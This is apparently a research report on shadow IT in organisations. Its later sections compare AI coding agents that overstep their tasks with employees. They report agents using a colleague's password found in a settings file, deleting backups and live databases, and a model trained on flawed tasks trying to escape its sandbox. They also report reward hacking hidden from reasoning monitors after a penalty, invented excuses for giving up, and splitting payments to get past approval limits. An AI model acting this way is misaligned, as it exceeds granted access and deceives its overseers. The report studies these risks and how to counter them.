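| Outcome | Systems | Deficiencies | Extent of use | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinued without a replacement | 3 | Technical and social | Small | Unimportant task, relaxed policies, distrust |
| Replaced | 5 | Technical and social | Small | Distrust |
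| Replaced | 4 | Technical and social | Small | Trust |
| Taken over by the IT department | 3 | None | Large | Important task, strict policies, distrust |
| Left with the business unit | 2 | None | Large | Important task, relaxed policies, distrust |
| Left with the business unit | 5 | None | Small | Important task, relaxed policies, distrust |

In these 22 cases, organizations discontinued every system that had both kinds of deficiency and kept every system that had neither. Hindsight may have made this pattern look stronger than it was, because managers have reason to remember the faults of systems they helped shut down and to forget the faults of systems they kept.

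### Three contrasting cases

Nobody replaced the truck computer used by a local subsidiary of a waste management company. The subsidiary wanted to route its trucks using GPS, but the company had no central system for this. The IT department had neither the resources nor the will to develop one, so the subsidiary hired a consultant with ties to a software company.

The project's platform, Windows CE, had limited capacity and soon became outdated. The consultant had set a price too low to sustain, and the software company went bankrupt. The computers were already in the trucks when the IT department got involved.

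The company discontinued the system and did not introduce another, because it considered the task too unimportant and was about to start a large project to replace its central business software. It postponed deciding on a new truck system until after that project. The case might have counted as "replaced" if the interview had taken place a few years later.

An employee at an IT services company had built a Microsoft Access database that helped automate the company's IT planning. Its data structure was chaotic, nobody could extend the database, and the company depended on that employee to keep it running. Unreliable data from the system contributed to serious planning failures and near-failures.

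The company replaced the database but involved its creator in the new system instead of treating them as a culprit. The creator could take ownership of the new system and was willing to share what they knew. Much of a home-made tool's value may lie in what its maker knows. An accountant who knows that a certain column needs correcting every March can easily pass this on, but may not bother if the company has just taken the database away.

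The third system automatically delivered outside market data to several business units at a mid-sized bank. The bank discovered it during a reorganization and kept it because it worked well and had many users. The IT department took it over because the bank had a strict policy of bringing scattered systems back under central control.

A customer database at another bank also worked well and had many users, but the marketing unit kept control of it. This bank had looser rules, which let business units hire outside IT firms fairly freely. The IT department wanted more control, but the marketing unit blocked the change and went on developing the database with an external consultant. The bank did add the database to its official list of applications.

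The quality of the two systems therefore doesn't explain who ended up running them. Policies and the departments' relative power seem to have mattered more. The marketing case also shows that business-managed IT, which is supposed to rest on an agreement with the IT department, can result from the IT department losing the argument.

### Why large systems survive

Organizations discontinued only two of the eight widely used systems in the sample but, based on the published totals, 13 of the 19 smaller ones. A system with many users is hard to remove because their work depends on it and other systems may exchange data with it.

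One of the two exceptions was a file-sharing service that had many users but was technically simple and not deeply embedded in anyone's routines. The other was a tool for managing customer relationships at an IT services company, which could replace it because employees had made additional Excel sheets to go with the new system.

Those sheets made the change easier to bear, but they may also have been new shadow IT. If the IT department didn't know about them, the company had replaced one large hidden system with a visible one and several small hidden ones.

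Most accounts in the study came from one person each, and often there were no documents to check them against. The researchers asked for cases that the interviewees found critical or revealing, and could learn only about systems that people were willing to discuss. Each of the six combinations rests on two to five systems. The shares in the tables therefore don't show how often each outcome occurs in general. The study also didn't measure whether the organizations were better off afterwards.

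Still, outcomes like these could discourage employees from disclosing their tools. Take the earlier example of a tool that saves 144 hours over a working year, and assume that official support would save its user another 20. If *c* is the chance that the IT department shuts the tool down and offers nothing instead, disclosure pays only if

(1 − *c*) × 164 > 144

That requires *c* to be below about 12%. In the sample, organizations discontinued 15% of the systems without replacing them. An employee who expected similar odds would do better to keep quiet, even if there were no punishment.

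A published procedure could improve those odds or at least make them clearer. Fürstenau and colleagues recommend that organizations be open about how they handle discovered systems, because a poorly justified shutdown can damage employees' motivation and their trust in the IT department.

### Who does what after adoption

Adoption can divide the work in several ways.

| Method | What the IT department does | What the business unit does |
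|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Runs, maintains and changes the tool | Uses it and requests changes |
| Shared responsibility | Handles tasks such as security and vendor management | Decides what the tool should do and may design it |
| Business unit in charge | Knows about the tool and sets basic rules | Does almost everything else |
| Official platform | Provides the infrastructure, data or building tools | Builds its own applications |
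| Approved equivalent | Chooses and runs a different tool | Moves its work to the new tool |

Whether the IT department should take over a system or leave it with the business unit depends mainly on risk and on who has the knowledge to run it. According to Klotz and colleagues' review, a takeover suits a system that is critical, raises serious security concerns or has become too much work for the business unit to maintain. The business unit can keep a system that is limited in scope or takes specialized business knowledge to run.

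With an official platform, the IT department doesn't have to approve every small tool. It could, for example, give analysts read-only access to a central database and let them build their own reports. The analysts couldn't damage the original data, and they would have less reason to keep private copies that soon differ from it.

In later case studies, Klotz found that shared responsibility was the most favorable option for business-managed IT. This is plausible, since the people who know the work can design the tool while specialists look after its security. But the two sides need to write down who does what. If a sales team and the IT department each assume the other closes old accounts, former employees will keep their access to client files.

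### Different rules for different technology

Györy, Cleven and colleagues (2012) interviewed the head of IT or another senior manager at each of ten Swiss and German organizations for *Exploring the Shadows*. They found that most of the organizations gave users more freedom with some kinds of technology than with others.

| Technology | Users decide | Users decide, under close monitoring | IT department controls |
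|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts and macros | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Hardware | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Software | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Web services | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The numbers are organizations. The row for web services adds up to only eight because the approach of the other two was unclear.

Scripts and macros are small programs that automate tasks inside other software, such as formatting a monthly report in Excel. Nine of the ten organizations let users write them, probably because a ban would be almost impossible to enforce and most scripts affect only one person's work. But one bank with 22,000 users had a dedicated budget for integrating scripts that had become critical to its business.

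Control was much tighter for software. One of the ten, a government body, had dismissed two people that year for installing their own software, a serious violation of its security policies. At the other extreme, a university department with 150 users and three IT staff left people to secure their own working environment. Its head of IT regarded shadow IT as the department's main source of innovation, but said this approach needed skilled, responsible users and a high initial investment in security.

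A company in the financial sector combined the two approaches. It let designers use Apple computers if they handled security, operation and support themselves, while the IT department provided only the basic infrastructure. This limits what the IT department has to maintain, but leaving security to designers makes sense only if a compromised computer can't do much damage to the rest of the network.

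Napa County in California faced a similar demand from some of its roughly 1,300 government employees, who insisted on using their own phones and other mobile devices for work. Gary Coverdale, the county's head of information security, could either enforce a ban on the devices or make them comply with the various regulations that applied to the county's data. He chose the second option, and the county installed software that gave employees secure access to its systems from many kinds of device.

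The county reportedly became more productive and saved money while complying with the rules. The evidence is weak because it comes from a case study by Good Technology, which sells such software. Györy and colleagues also did part of their research in the interest of Salesforce, which sells online software to businesses and so stands to gain if companies become more relaxed about outside services.

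Napa's approach is useful mainly as an example of partial adoption, because the county had to manage only the part of an employee's phone that touched its own data. Györy and colleagues still call the phones shadow IT, but they stopped being shadow IT by this report's definition once the county approved them.

### A university takes over its shadow system

The history of the university system Webfuse suggests that a takeover can spoil a tool without changing the software. *Shadow Systems* is based on interviews with 17 people at Central Queensland University in Australia, including users, developers, IT staff and senior managers. Behrens also worked there, which made it easier to find people who would talk openly.

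An academic who knew what colleagues needed for their teaching started Webfuse in 1996. One of its most popular functions transferred students' final results to the university's central system. Without it, staff had to check reports line by line to see whether each result had arrived, and some courses had 2,000 results. One academic said that with Webfuse the job took two clicks and a look at the list of errors.

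When an administrator complained about problems with this transfer, a Webfuse developer offered to add a function for it. By contrast, one of the managers responsible for the central system said that its users could wait "weeks, months, years and sometimes never" for an answer.

By then, the faculty had solved some of the usual problems of shadow IT with Webfuse. It kept the documentation up to date, made sure that no developer had knowledge the others lacked, and gave the developers official job descriptions. The system was not secret either, but it lacked the support of the IT division and some senior managers.

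In August 2003, senior managers heard that Webfuse was presenting inaccurate information and ordered an immediate shutdown of parts of it. Many staff needed those parts every day to manage their courses. After senior academics protested, it emerged that the information was accurate and that the person who reported the problem had misunderstood. The managers withdrew the order.

Later, a senior supporter left and the successor was hostile to the system. Interviewees believed this eventually led the university to transfer Webfuse and its developers to the IT division. The division had other priorities and moved some developers to different projects. Support gradually declined, and many people expected Webfuse would not survive.

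The transfer gave the university more formal control, but it separated the developers from the people whose problems they had been solving. A manager in the IT division admitted that Webfuse would probably have been less successful if the division had been in charge from the start.

Users who loved the old arrangement may have judged the new one harshly, and Behrens was writing before the outcome was clear. One case also isn't enough to conclude that takeovers usually end this way. The bank's market data system also went to an IT department, but the researchers didn't report how well it worked afterwards. Still, the Webfuse case suggests agreeing on terms before a takeover. The university could have reserved a fixed amount of the developers' time for the faculty's requests, or moved only security and backups to the IT division.

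### How tools return to the shadow

Adoption isn't always permanent. In *From Shadow IT to Business-managed IT and Back Again*, Klotz, Westner and Strahringer (2020) use four short case studies to describe how responsibility for a system can change during its lifetime. They conclude that organizations should plan for such changes when deciding who governs a system.

An approved tool can become shadow IT again without anyone intending to hide it. For example, a sales team and the IT department might agree that the team can run a client database containing only names and phone numbers. Two years later, both people who made the agreement have left, and the team has added contracts and bank details. The IT department still lists the database but no longer knows what it contains.

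A takeover can also create new shadow IT if it leaves users without something they need. *Shadow Systems, Risk, and Shifting Power Relations in Organizations* (2017), Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner's study of a mid-sized savings bank, describes two opposing cycles. When business needs changed and the business units were distant from the IT department, pressure on time and costs drove the units to use shadow systems. When people saw those systems as a risk, the bank shut them down or brought them under central control.

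Each cycle can plausibly reinforce the other. If central control slows changes, the units come under time pressure again and somebody starts a new spreadsheet. An organization that repeatedly shuts down or takes over hidden systems without speeding up its official ones will probably keep finding more.

### Approved AI as a substitute

Many employers hope that an approved AI tool will stop employees from using unapproved ones. After years of restrictions, Samsung offered its staff chatbots made by other companies. The US House of Representatives barred staff from using Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot in March 2024, then announced in September 2025 that it would offer them a version of it. These reversals do not show that unapproved use fell.

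The number of employees who use an approved tool doesn't show how many have stopped using unapproved ones. Suppose that 400 of a company's 1,000 employees use public chatbots without permission. A year after the company introduces an approved chatbot, 700 employees use it. Those 700 could include all 600 people who had never used a chatbot at work and only 100 of the 400 who had. Even those 100 might still use public chatbots for some tasks.

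To measure the effect, the company would need to count unapproved use before and after introducing the tool. It would also need a comparison group, because AI use is growing anyway. It could get one by introducing the tool in a few randomly chosen departments first and comparing them with the rest. Network data would be more reliable than a survey, because employees may be less willing to admit using a public chatbot once they have an official one. But network data would miss use on private phones, so the best study would use both.

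The evidence is indirect and not very encouraging. Many workers in the Ricoh survey said they used unapproved AI tools because of friction in the approved ones, and employees of the Dutch company kept using outside file services even though the official storage was good. Providing an approved tool is therefore not enough to end unapproved use, though such use might have been even higher without it.

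The earlier inequality can be used to estimate how good an approved substitute has to be. With the same figures, an employee who uses the outside tool can expect to lose 6 hours, 2 to set-up and 4 to the penalty. Over 48 working weeks, the employee still gains if the outside tool saves more than 7.5 minutes a week compared with the approved one.

For someone who has already set up an account with an outside tool, the approved tool's advantage falls to five minutes. An approved chatbot could easily waste that much time if it makes employees log in again every morning or can't open a common type of file. Employers can increase the advantage by blocking outside tools or enforcing the rules more strictly, but they may get better results from finding out which small annoyances drive people away.

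An approved tool can be worth buying even if it replaces no unapproved use, because it may help the 600 people in the example who had followed the rules and gone without. But an employer who reports that productivity gain as a reduction in shadow AI is measuring the wrong thing.

### What adoption costs

When an organization adopts a tool, its IT department has to review it, connect it to other systems, train people and answer their questions for as long as they use it. Several of the organizations in Györy and colleagues' study said that letting users choose their own technology required a high initial investment in secure services and standard connections. One carmaker had 80 users for every member of its IT staff, so supporting even a small tool for each team would soon have overwhelmed the department.

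The approved version of a tool may also lack some of what made the original attractive. A public file service lets an employee send a document to a client in seconds. The official version may require the client to register, and the file may expire after a week. These restrictions can be sensible, but they take extra time.

Compared with leaving a tool alone, adopting it is worthwhile if

*n* × (*D* − *L*) > *C*

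Here *n* is the number of people who already use the tool, *D* is the reduction in expected damage per user each year, *L* is the value of the features each user loses, and *C* is the yearly cost of reviewing and maintaining the tool.

If adoption lowers each user's yearly chance of causing a breach from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, it saves an expected $3,996 per user a year at the average breach cost of $4.44 million used earlier. If the approved version takes each user an extra half hour a week, the lost time is worth $1,200 a year at $50 an hour. With review and maintenance at $50,000 a year, adoption pays for itself if the tool has at least 18 users.

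Adopting a safer tool on these terms can instead lose money, no matter how many people already use it. If the chance of a breach falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, the benefit is only about $400 per user, much less than the value of the lost time. The organization would do better to keep the original features, or to record that the tool exists and otherwise leave it alone.

The formula leaves out employees who avoided the tool because it was unapproved, and they may benefit most from adoption. If 100 of them start using the approved version and each saves 2.5 hours a week, the time saved is worth $600,000 a year. Even if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a breach, the expected damage is only $44,400.

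But wider use also makes a mistaken approval more harmful. Employees who were careful with an unofficial tool may become less careful once the company has endorsed it. Samsung engineers leaked company data through a chatbot they had permission to use.

A tool can also become unsafe after an organization has correctly approved it. Its vendor may change the terms, sell the business or add an AI feature that sends documents to another company. The Australian infrastructure operators described earlier had this problem with software that gained AI features nobody had assessed.

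A small risk per tool adds up over a long list of approved tools. If a company has approved 100 tools and each has a 2% chance of becoming unsafe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%, assuming the risks are independent. A review at the time of purchase can't catch these changes. The company needs to repeat the review, starting with the tools that hold the most sensitive data, and plan in advance how to move people off a tool that becomes unsafe.

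## How AI agents that reach for unapproved tools compare with employees

An employee asks an approved coding agent, which writes and runs software, to turn a folder of sales reports into charts. The computer lacks a charting library that the agent needs, so the agent downloads it from the internet. It then connects to an outside mapping service to show sales by region. The latest figures are in a database the agent has no access to, but it finds a colleague's password in a settings file and uses that. The employee gets good charts and may never learn about any of the three steps.

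Many companies let developers install public libraries, and some would not object to the mapping service. Using the password is more serious, because being able to read it doesn't give the agent permission to use it.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes two ways an assistant can go beyond its task. Action overreach means doing something the task didn't require, such as phoning an airport without being asked. Data overreach means reading something the task didn't cover, such as a user's bank activity to help with a trip budget. In both examples the agent is trying to be useful, like most employees who use shadow IT.

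### How often agents exceed their task

The best measurements cover any action outside the scope of a task, from using unapproved tools to deleting the wrong files or changing settings that nobody mentioned.

In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues tested four coding products on 500 harmless requests, in about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are trash, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. Three of the four products deleted the backup.

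Qu and colleagues cite two similar cases outside the laboratory. An agent from the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and an agent running in the code editor Cursor erased a company's live database and its backup in 2026.

*SNARE* (2026) extended this work to 10,000 runs, pairing four agent products with five models. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three products 128 maintenance tasks each, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. For every task, a reference answer listed what the agent was allowed to change.

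| Source | Product | Share of runs or tasks that went out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI | 5.4% to 27.7%, depending on product and model |
| Qu and colleagues | OpenHands | 0.2% to 4.5%, depending on model |
| *SNARE* | Four products with five models | 4.8% to 57.2%, depending on the pairing |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Code | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen Code | 19% |
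| Yang and colleagues | Codex | 42% |

The figures from Yang and colleagues cover only tasks that ended with an out-of-scope change, so they leave out cases where the product's automatic approval check stopped the agent before it made one.

Newer models can do much better on such tests. When Anthropic tested its models in an isolated computing environment, Claude Mythos 5.2 overstepped its limits in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

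None of these rates applies directly to everyday work, since most office requests probably don't tempt an agent to act recklessly. Every task in the study did, because Qu and colleagues accepted a scenario only if a scripted reckless agent would cause more trouble in it than a scripted cautious one.

The rates also can't be compared with those from the employee surveys, because the surveys count people who have ever broken a rule, while the benchmarks count single runs. An agent that oversteps in 5% of its tasks has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 tasks, if the tasks are independent. To find out whether agents overstep more often than people, researchers would have to give both the same tasks, which none of these studies did.

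### Which causes carry over

Most of the reasons employees use unapproved tools have some counterpart in AI agents. Some of these counterparts arise in training, when the developer shapes the model's behavior, and others in deployment, when the agent does its work.

| Cause in employees | Counterpart in training | Counterpart in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked work | Tasks that are hard to finish with the tools provided | A missing library or permission |
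| Slow approval | Tasks with nobody available to ask | A person who takes hours to answer |
| Unclear rules | Tasks that don't state any limits | Requests that leave limits out |
| Reward for results | Scores for finished tasks | None |
| Peers | Examples of how people work | Files left by people or other agents |
| Fear of punishment | Penalties that change the model | None known |
| Shame | None known | None known |

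A missing library stops an agent much as a missing function stops an employee, but the benchmarks offer little evidence that blocked work drives agents to overstep. Agents could finish every task in Qu and colleagues' benchmark within the task's scope, yet many went outside it. In that respect they resemble the Dutch employees who used outside file services out of habit. A better test would give each agent the same task with and without a library it needs, and compare how often it fetches something unapproved.

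An employee who waits 12 weeks for a tool to be approved loses the hours it would have saved. An agent loses nothing by waiting, but its user's work is delayed. If the agent stops at 1 a.m. to ask a question and the user reads it at 9 a.m., the work is eight hours late. After a few such mornings, the user has good reason to let the agent act without asking. The agent then takes the unapproved step because the user is impatient.

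OpenHands, the product with the lowest rates of overstepping in Qu and colleagues' study, is designed to ask before it continues. The model Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model. But asking isn't a dependable safeguard, because the highest rate in *SNARE*, 57.2%, also came from OpenHands, running the model GLM-5.

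The evidence is strongest for **unclear rules** as a cause. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets (numbered work requests) but doesn't say whose files. Under the reference answer, the agent may delete only the user's own. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that the three agents proposed, 132 broke rules like this one, which appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

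The agents proposed out-of-scope actions in only one of 96 runs when the request named exactly what to change, but in 44 of 96 when it gave only a range of tickets and left out the word "my". Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and ran all 128 tasks again with each agent. The agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in these 384 runs.

Qu and colleagues found a similar effect with pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the request stated what the user had consented to. Claude Code overstepped 17.1% of the time when the request left this out and never when the request included it.

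This contrasts with the survey of employees by Vance and colleagues, in which mentioning that an act broke company policy made no significant difference to people's intentions. But the agents had an easier test, because their rule was in the request itself and covered exactly the cases the researchers later checked. An employee may have to remember a rule from a training course two years ago. Qu and colleagues also warn that an agent given an explicit statement may just match its actions to the text, which doesn't show that it can work out sensible limits when nobody states them.

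Breaking an unstated rule may not count as disobedience. A new employee given the same vague request might also delete a colleague's files. In many of the measured cases, the agents were more like the employees who had never heard of a policy than those who knowingly broke one.

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader checks only whether the finished program works, a run that used somebody else's password scores as well as one that did everything properly, and better than one that stopped to ask and left the task unfinished.

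Qu and colleagues point out that standard tests of coding ability check only the requested result, so an agent can destroy a live system's passwords and still pass. It is not known how much graders that check only the result contribute to overreach in current products. Wood's experiment on bonuses showed that human evaluators can be stricter.

An employee may use a forbidden tool today to earn a bonus next month, but a deployed agent usually has no such reward to gain. Training has already shaped its behavior, which can continue even when nobody is scoring its work.

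**Peers.** Employees find it easier to break a rule when they see colleagues breaking it. Agents learn from text and code written by people, including many scripts that install whatever they need. An agent may also find such scripts in its project and do the same. This is plausible, but none of these benchmarks tested it.

**Fear of punishment and shame.** An agent has no salary or career to lose, so a company can't deter it by threatening either. The developer can penalize bad behavior during training, but this changes the model itself, which is closer to forming a habit than to making a threat.

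These experiments provide no evidence of anything like shame either. An agent may write that it used a password because the user needed the charts quickly, which sounds like one of the neutralizations described earlier. But that explanation doesn't show that the agent had any guilt to relieve, or that the justification caused the action.

In their introduction, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues name three common drivers of shadow AI among employees: pressure to be productive, gaps in what official tools can do, and unclear guidance. All three have counterparts in agents. The main difference is what restrains them, since an employee tempted by a tool may still worry about being caught or feel bad about using it.

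### Copies, speed and records

Employees in the same company differ in their attitudes to rules. Some would never use a colleague's password, and others would do it without hesitation. Copies of one AI agent share the same tendencies, though they don't all act identically because a model's output varies from run to run. If a company runs 500 copies and a certain phrase in a request leads one to delete too much, it will probably lead many others to do the same.

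Agents from different companies can also share a weakness. For example, three of the four products deleted the same password file. A firm that uses two products to avoid depending on either one may therefore get less protection than it expects.

Shared habits also make some problems easier to fix. Training 500 employees takes months and leaves some unconvinced, while replacing a model or changing its standing instructions affects every copy at once. But switching to a different pairing of product and model could also greatly increase a company's problem in a single day, since rates in *SNARE* differed by a factor of about 12 between the best and worst pairings.

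AI agents can work much faster than employees, so even a low rate of unapproved steps can lead to many of them. An employee who does five tasks a day and takes an unapproved step in 1 in 200 of them would take one about every eight weeks. An agent with the same rate that completes 400 tasks a day would take two every day. If somebody reviews its work every Friday, about ten will have accumulated by then, and later work may already depend on them.

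An operator can record what an agent does in far more detail than it could ethically record an employee's day. An employer can't reconstruct what a worker typed into a chatbot on a private phone. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes searching about 481 million records of its models' activity for unauthorized access to outside systems. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million records, which the company's AI model Claude then reviewed.

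The same search shows that having records is not enough to catch every incident. An earlier scan of roughly 141,000 records missed an incident from January 2026 because it did not include the relevant records, and the company found the incident only in August. The broader search then found no further incidents of similar or greater severity.

Records can also be incomplete. Qu and colleagues had to collect data in two ways, because a log of the commands an agent runs doesn't show the files it opens or edits with its built-in tools. An operator who reads only the command log could miss that an agent had opened a password file.

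### What happens when training penalizes openness

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text can show that an agent is about to take a shortcut, and a developer may be tempted to penalize the model for mentioning it. Google did this by accident, and the result was similar to what can happen when an employer punishes people for admitting that they use an unapproved tool.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task as intended (reward hacking), for example by writing a program that recognizes the test questions and prints the expected answers. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from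 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more of Google's safety card for the model. The 61% refers to how often words associated with reward hacking appeared in the model's reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. A developer who watched only the reasoning would therefore have seen a large improvement while the behavior was getting worse.

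A rough calculation shows how misleading the 61% could be. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start of the run and the number then rose by 26%, in line with the signs in its solutions:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

On these assumptions, the number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, while the number it didn't mention quadrupled. Telltale words fell much more, which suggests that the model also used fewer of them when it did mention a shortcut, although the two measures may not match well.

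The penalty probably caused the change, because the model's mentions of reward hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty was not based on its reasoning.

The experiments with job applicants described earlier had a similar result, because some applicants hid their AI use when they were required to disclose it. In both cases, pressure on the visible sign of a behavior made the sign less common than the behavior. An employer that counts admissions and a developer that counts suspicious words can therefore both mistake hidden behavior for compliance.

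The comparison has several limits:

- Employees who hide a chatbot usually know that they are hiding it and why. Training can make silence more common simply because silent runs score better, without any intention to deceive.
- The penalty acted on the model while it was still learning. A workplace ban acts on people who already have their habits and can weigh the risk for themselves.
- Google analyzed a single small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may be different elsewhere.
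- The model was gaming its scores, not reaching for unapproved tools. An agent that installs a forbidden program leaves a trace on the computer whether or not it mentions the program in its reasoning.

The evidence of concealment is also better for the model than for workplaces, because Google could compare what the model wrote with what it did, at both the start and end of training. Researchers have rarely had such measurements for workplace bans.

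### When unapproved tools create more tools

An AI agent can write a script that calls a language model and schedule the script to run every night. Unlike a spreadsheet that an employee builds in secret, the script may then produce more files and programs without anyone asking for them. Canale and Soulis base their growth model on this possibility.

They call the things an agent leaves behind artifacts, which include scripts, automations, installed packages and connections to other services. If *X* is the number of unapproved artifacts in an organization this month, next month's number is

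(1 − *δ* + *σφ*) × *X* + *ρ* × *A*

- *δ* (delta) is the share of artifacts that disappear each month, because the organization removes them or people abandon them.
- *φ* (phi) is the share of artifacts that are themselves agents and can create others.
- *σ* (sigma) is the number of new artifacts each of those creates per month without a person's involvement.
- *A* is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent.
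- *ρ* (rho) is the number of artifacts each of those employees creates per month with its help.

If *σφ* is smaller than *δ*, the number of artifacts eventually levels off. If it is larger, artifacts multiply faster than the organization retires them, and their number grows exponentially even if no more employees start using agents.

Suppose one artifact in five is an agent and each agent creates one new artifact every two months. Then *σφ* is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and the organization has to retire more than 10% of its artifacts each month to keep the total from growing without limit.

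The table applies this to a company of 1,000 people who all start using unapproved agents at once and create half an artifact each per month. The second column shows ordinary shadow IT for comparison, with 0.05 new tools per employee per month, of which the company retires 5%. Canale and Soulis use the same illustrative rates for agents but let adoption rise gradually.

| Time | Ordinary shadow IT | Agents, 15% retired per month | Agents, 5% retired per month |
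|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 460 | 4,600 | 8,000 |
| 2 years | 710 | 7,100 | 22,300 |
| 3 years | 840 | 8,400 | 47,900 |
| 5 years | 950 | 9,500 | 176,800 |

At a retirement rate of 15%, the total levels off at 10,000 artifacts, or ten per employee, which is still ten times the level of ordinary shadow IT. At a rate of 5%, the total keeps growing.

The third column would be the same for a company that retired only 5% of its artifacts a month but whose artifacts never created anything by themselves, because in both cases the stock shrinks by 5% a month before employees add to it. So in this example, most of the first-year increase over ordinary shadow IT comes from employees making more tools because agents have made it easy. Artifacts that create other artifacts matter more later.

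The threshold also matters less in practice than it might seem. If the retirement rate stays at 5%, a company with a *σφ* of 0.04 eventually levels off at 50,000 artifacts, while the total at a company with a *σφ* of 0.06 grows forever. But after five years the two companies have about 22,600 and 40,800 artifacts. Both have a serious problem, and neither could easily tell from its own numbers which side of the threshold it was on.

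Canale and Soulis chose the model's numbers to illustrate their argument and don't claim that any organization is above the threshold. They know of no measurement of *σ*, on which exponential growth depends. The nearest evidence they cite is that tools which change things, rather than only read them, rose from 27% to 65% of tool use through the Model Context Protocol in little more than a year. This shows that agents act more often, but not that what they leave behind creates anything further.

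The exponential growth also follows directly from the form of the equation, but a real company would run out of useful tasks, money for computing or people's attention long before the numbers became extremely large. The model gives every artifact equal weight, so a forgotten script that once renamed some photos counts as much as an automation that reads customer records every night.

A company could measure the missing quantity by recording, for every new script or automation, whether a person asked for it or an existing automation produced it unprompted. Over a few months, it could compare the number produced unprompted with the total number of scripts and automations that disappeared. Even a rough count would be more informative than another set of illustrative numbers.

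## How operators can respond to agents' use of tools

The agent in the sales-chart example downloaded a library, connected to an outside mapping service and used a colleague's password without asking anyone. An operator can make such steps less likely by restricting what the agent can access and giving it a way to request further access.

### A request, step by step

Suppose the agent wants to use the mapping service, which isn't on the operator's allowlist.

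1. The agent stops before it sends the service anything.
2. It states what it needs and why. Here, it wants to send the service the names and sales totals of 12 regions, once, to draw a map.
3. It proposes an approved alternative, such as coloring in a map file with a charting library the company already allows.
4. It continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as the written summary. If nothing else is left to do, it waits.
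5. The operator refuses the request, grants it once or adds the service to the allowlist.

If the alternative is good enough, the operator can simply choose it, and nobody has to review the mapping service.

Operators who refuse an agent's request should make clear how much they are ruling out. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about permission decisions. One interviewee had refused several requests from the coding agent Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. An agent told "don't use this mapping service" is still free to look for another one, so an operator who doesn't want sales figures sent outside the company should say that.

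A one-time grant needs a limit on the total. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), splitting a payment into small pieces always got around an approval rule with no limit on the combined amount, and never got around a rule with one. Permission to send 12 sales totals once shouldn't let the agent send 12 more every hour. Adding a tool to the allowlist affects every later task, so it deserves the closest review.

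Operators also need a description they can trust of the command they are asked to approve. The agent usually writes this description, so a dangerous command can come with a reassuring explanation. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which examines the software that surrounds a model, recommends that this software show its own warning before the agent's description. Once a request has gone to a person, the software should never answer it for them. Four of the five systems tested wait indefinitely for an answer. This is safe, but an agent that can't do other work meanwhile may sit idle all night.

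Even an accurate approval prompt may not help if it shows only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

### What training has to reward

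An agent is unlikely to follow this procedure reliably if training rewarded it for finishing tasks by forbidden means. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that training tasks a model can cheat on, or can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misbehavior. In spring 2026, the company stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as exploitable grading or no valid solution.

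Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed sets of tasks. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its restricted environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of the company's public models, did not misbehave as much. A normal training run should contain far fewer bad examples, but the experiment shows that the habit can spread beyond the tasks where the model learned it.

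Training therefore has to reward an agent for truthfully reporting that it can't finish a task within the rules. It also has to include a check that the report is true, because a model can learn to give up too easily. When Anthropic examined training runs in which one of its models had argued its way around a constraint, almost a fifth involved an invented excuse for giving up.

Developers could check such reports by writing tasks in pairs, one with the tool the agent needs and one without it, so that they would know which reports are true. The table shows the average scores two graders would give three kinds of agent if half of the tasks were impossible to finish within the rules. The first grader gives 1 point for every finished task. The second gives 1 point for finishing within the rules or truthfully reporting that this is impossible, and 0 for anything else.

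| What the agent does | Grader that checks only the result | Grader that checks rules and reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports every task as impossible | 0 | 0.5 |
| Finishes every task, with an unapproved tool where necessary | 1 | 0.5 |
| Finishes what the rules allow and reports the rest | 0.5 | 1 |

Of the two graders, the first scores the agent that breaks the rules higher, and the second scores the honest one higher. Training should also include simulated operators who sometimes grant a request, sometimes refuse it and sometimes don't reply. A small deduction for unnecessary requests would keep the agent from asking about everything.

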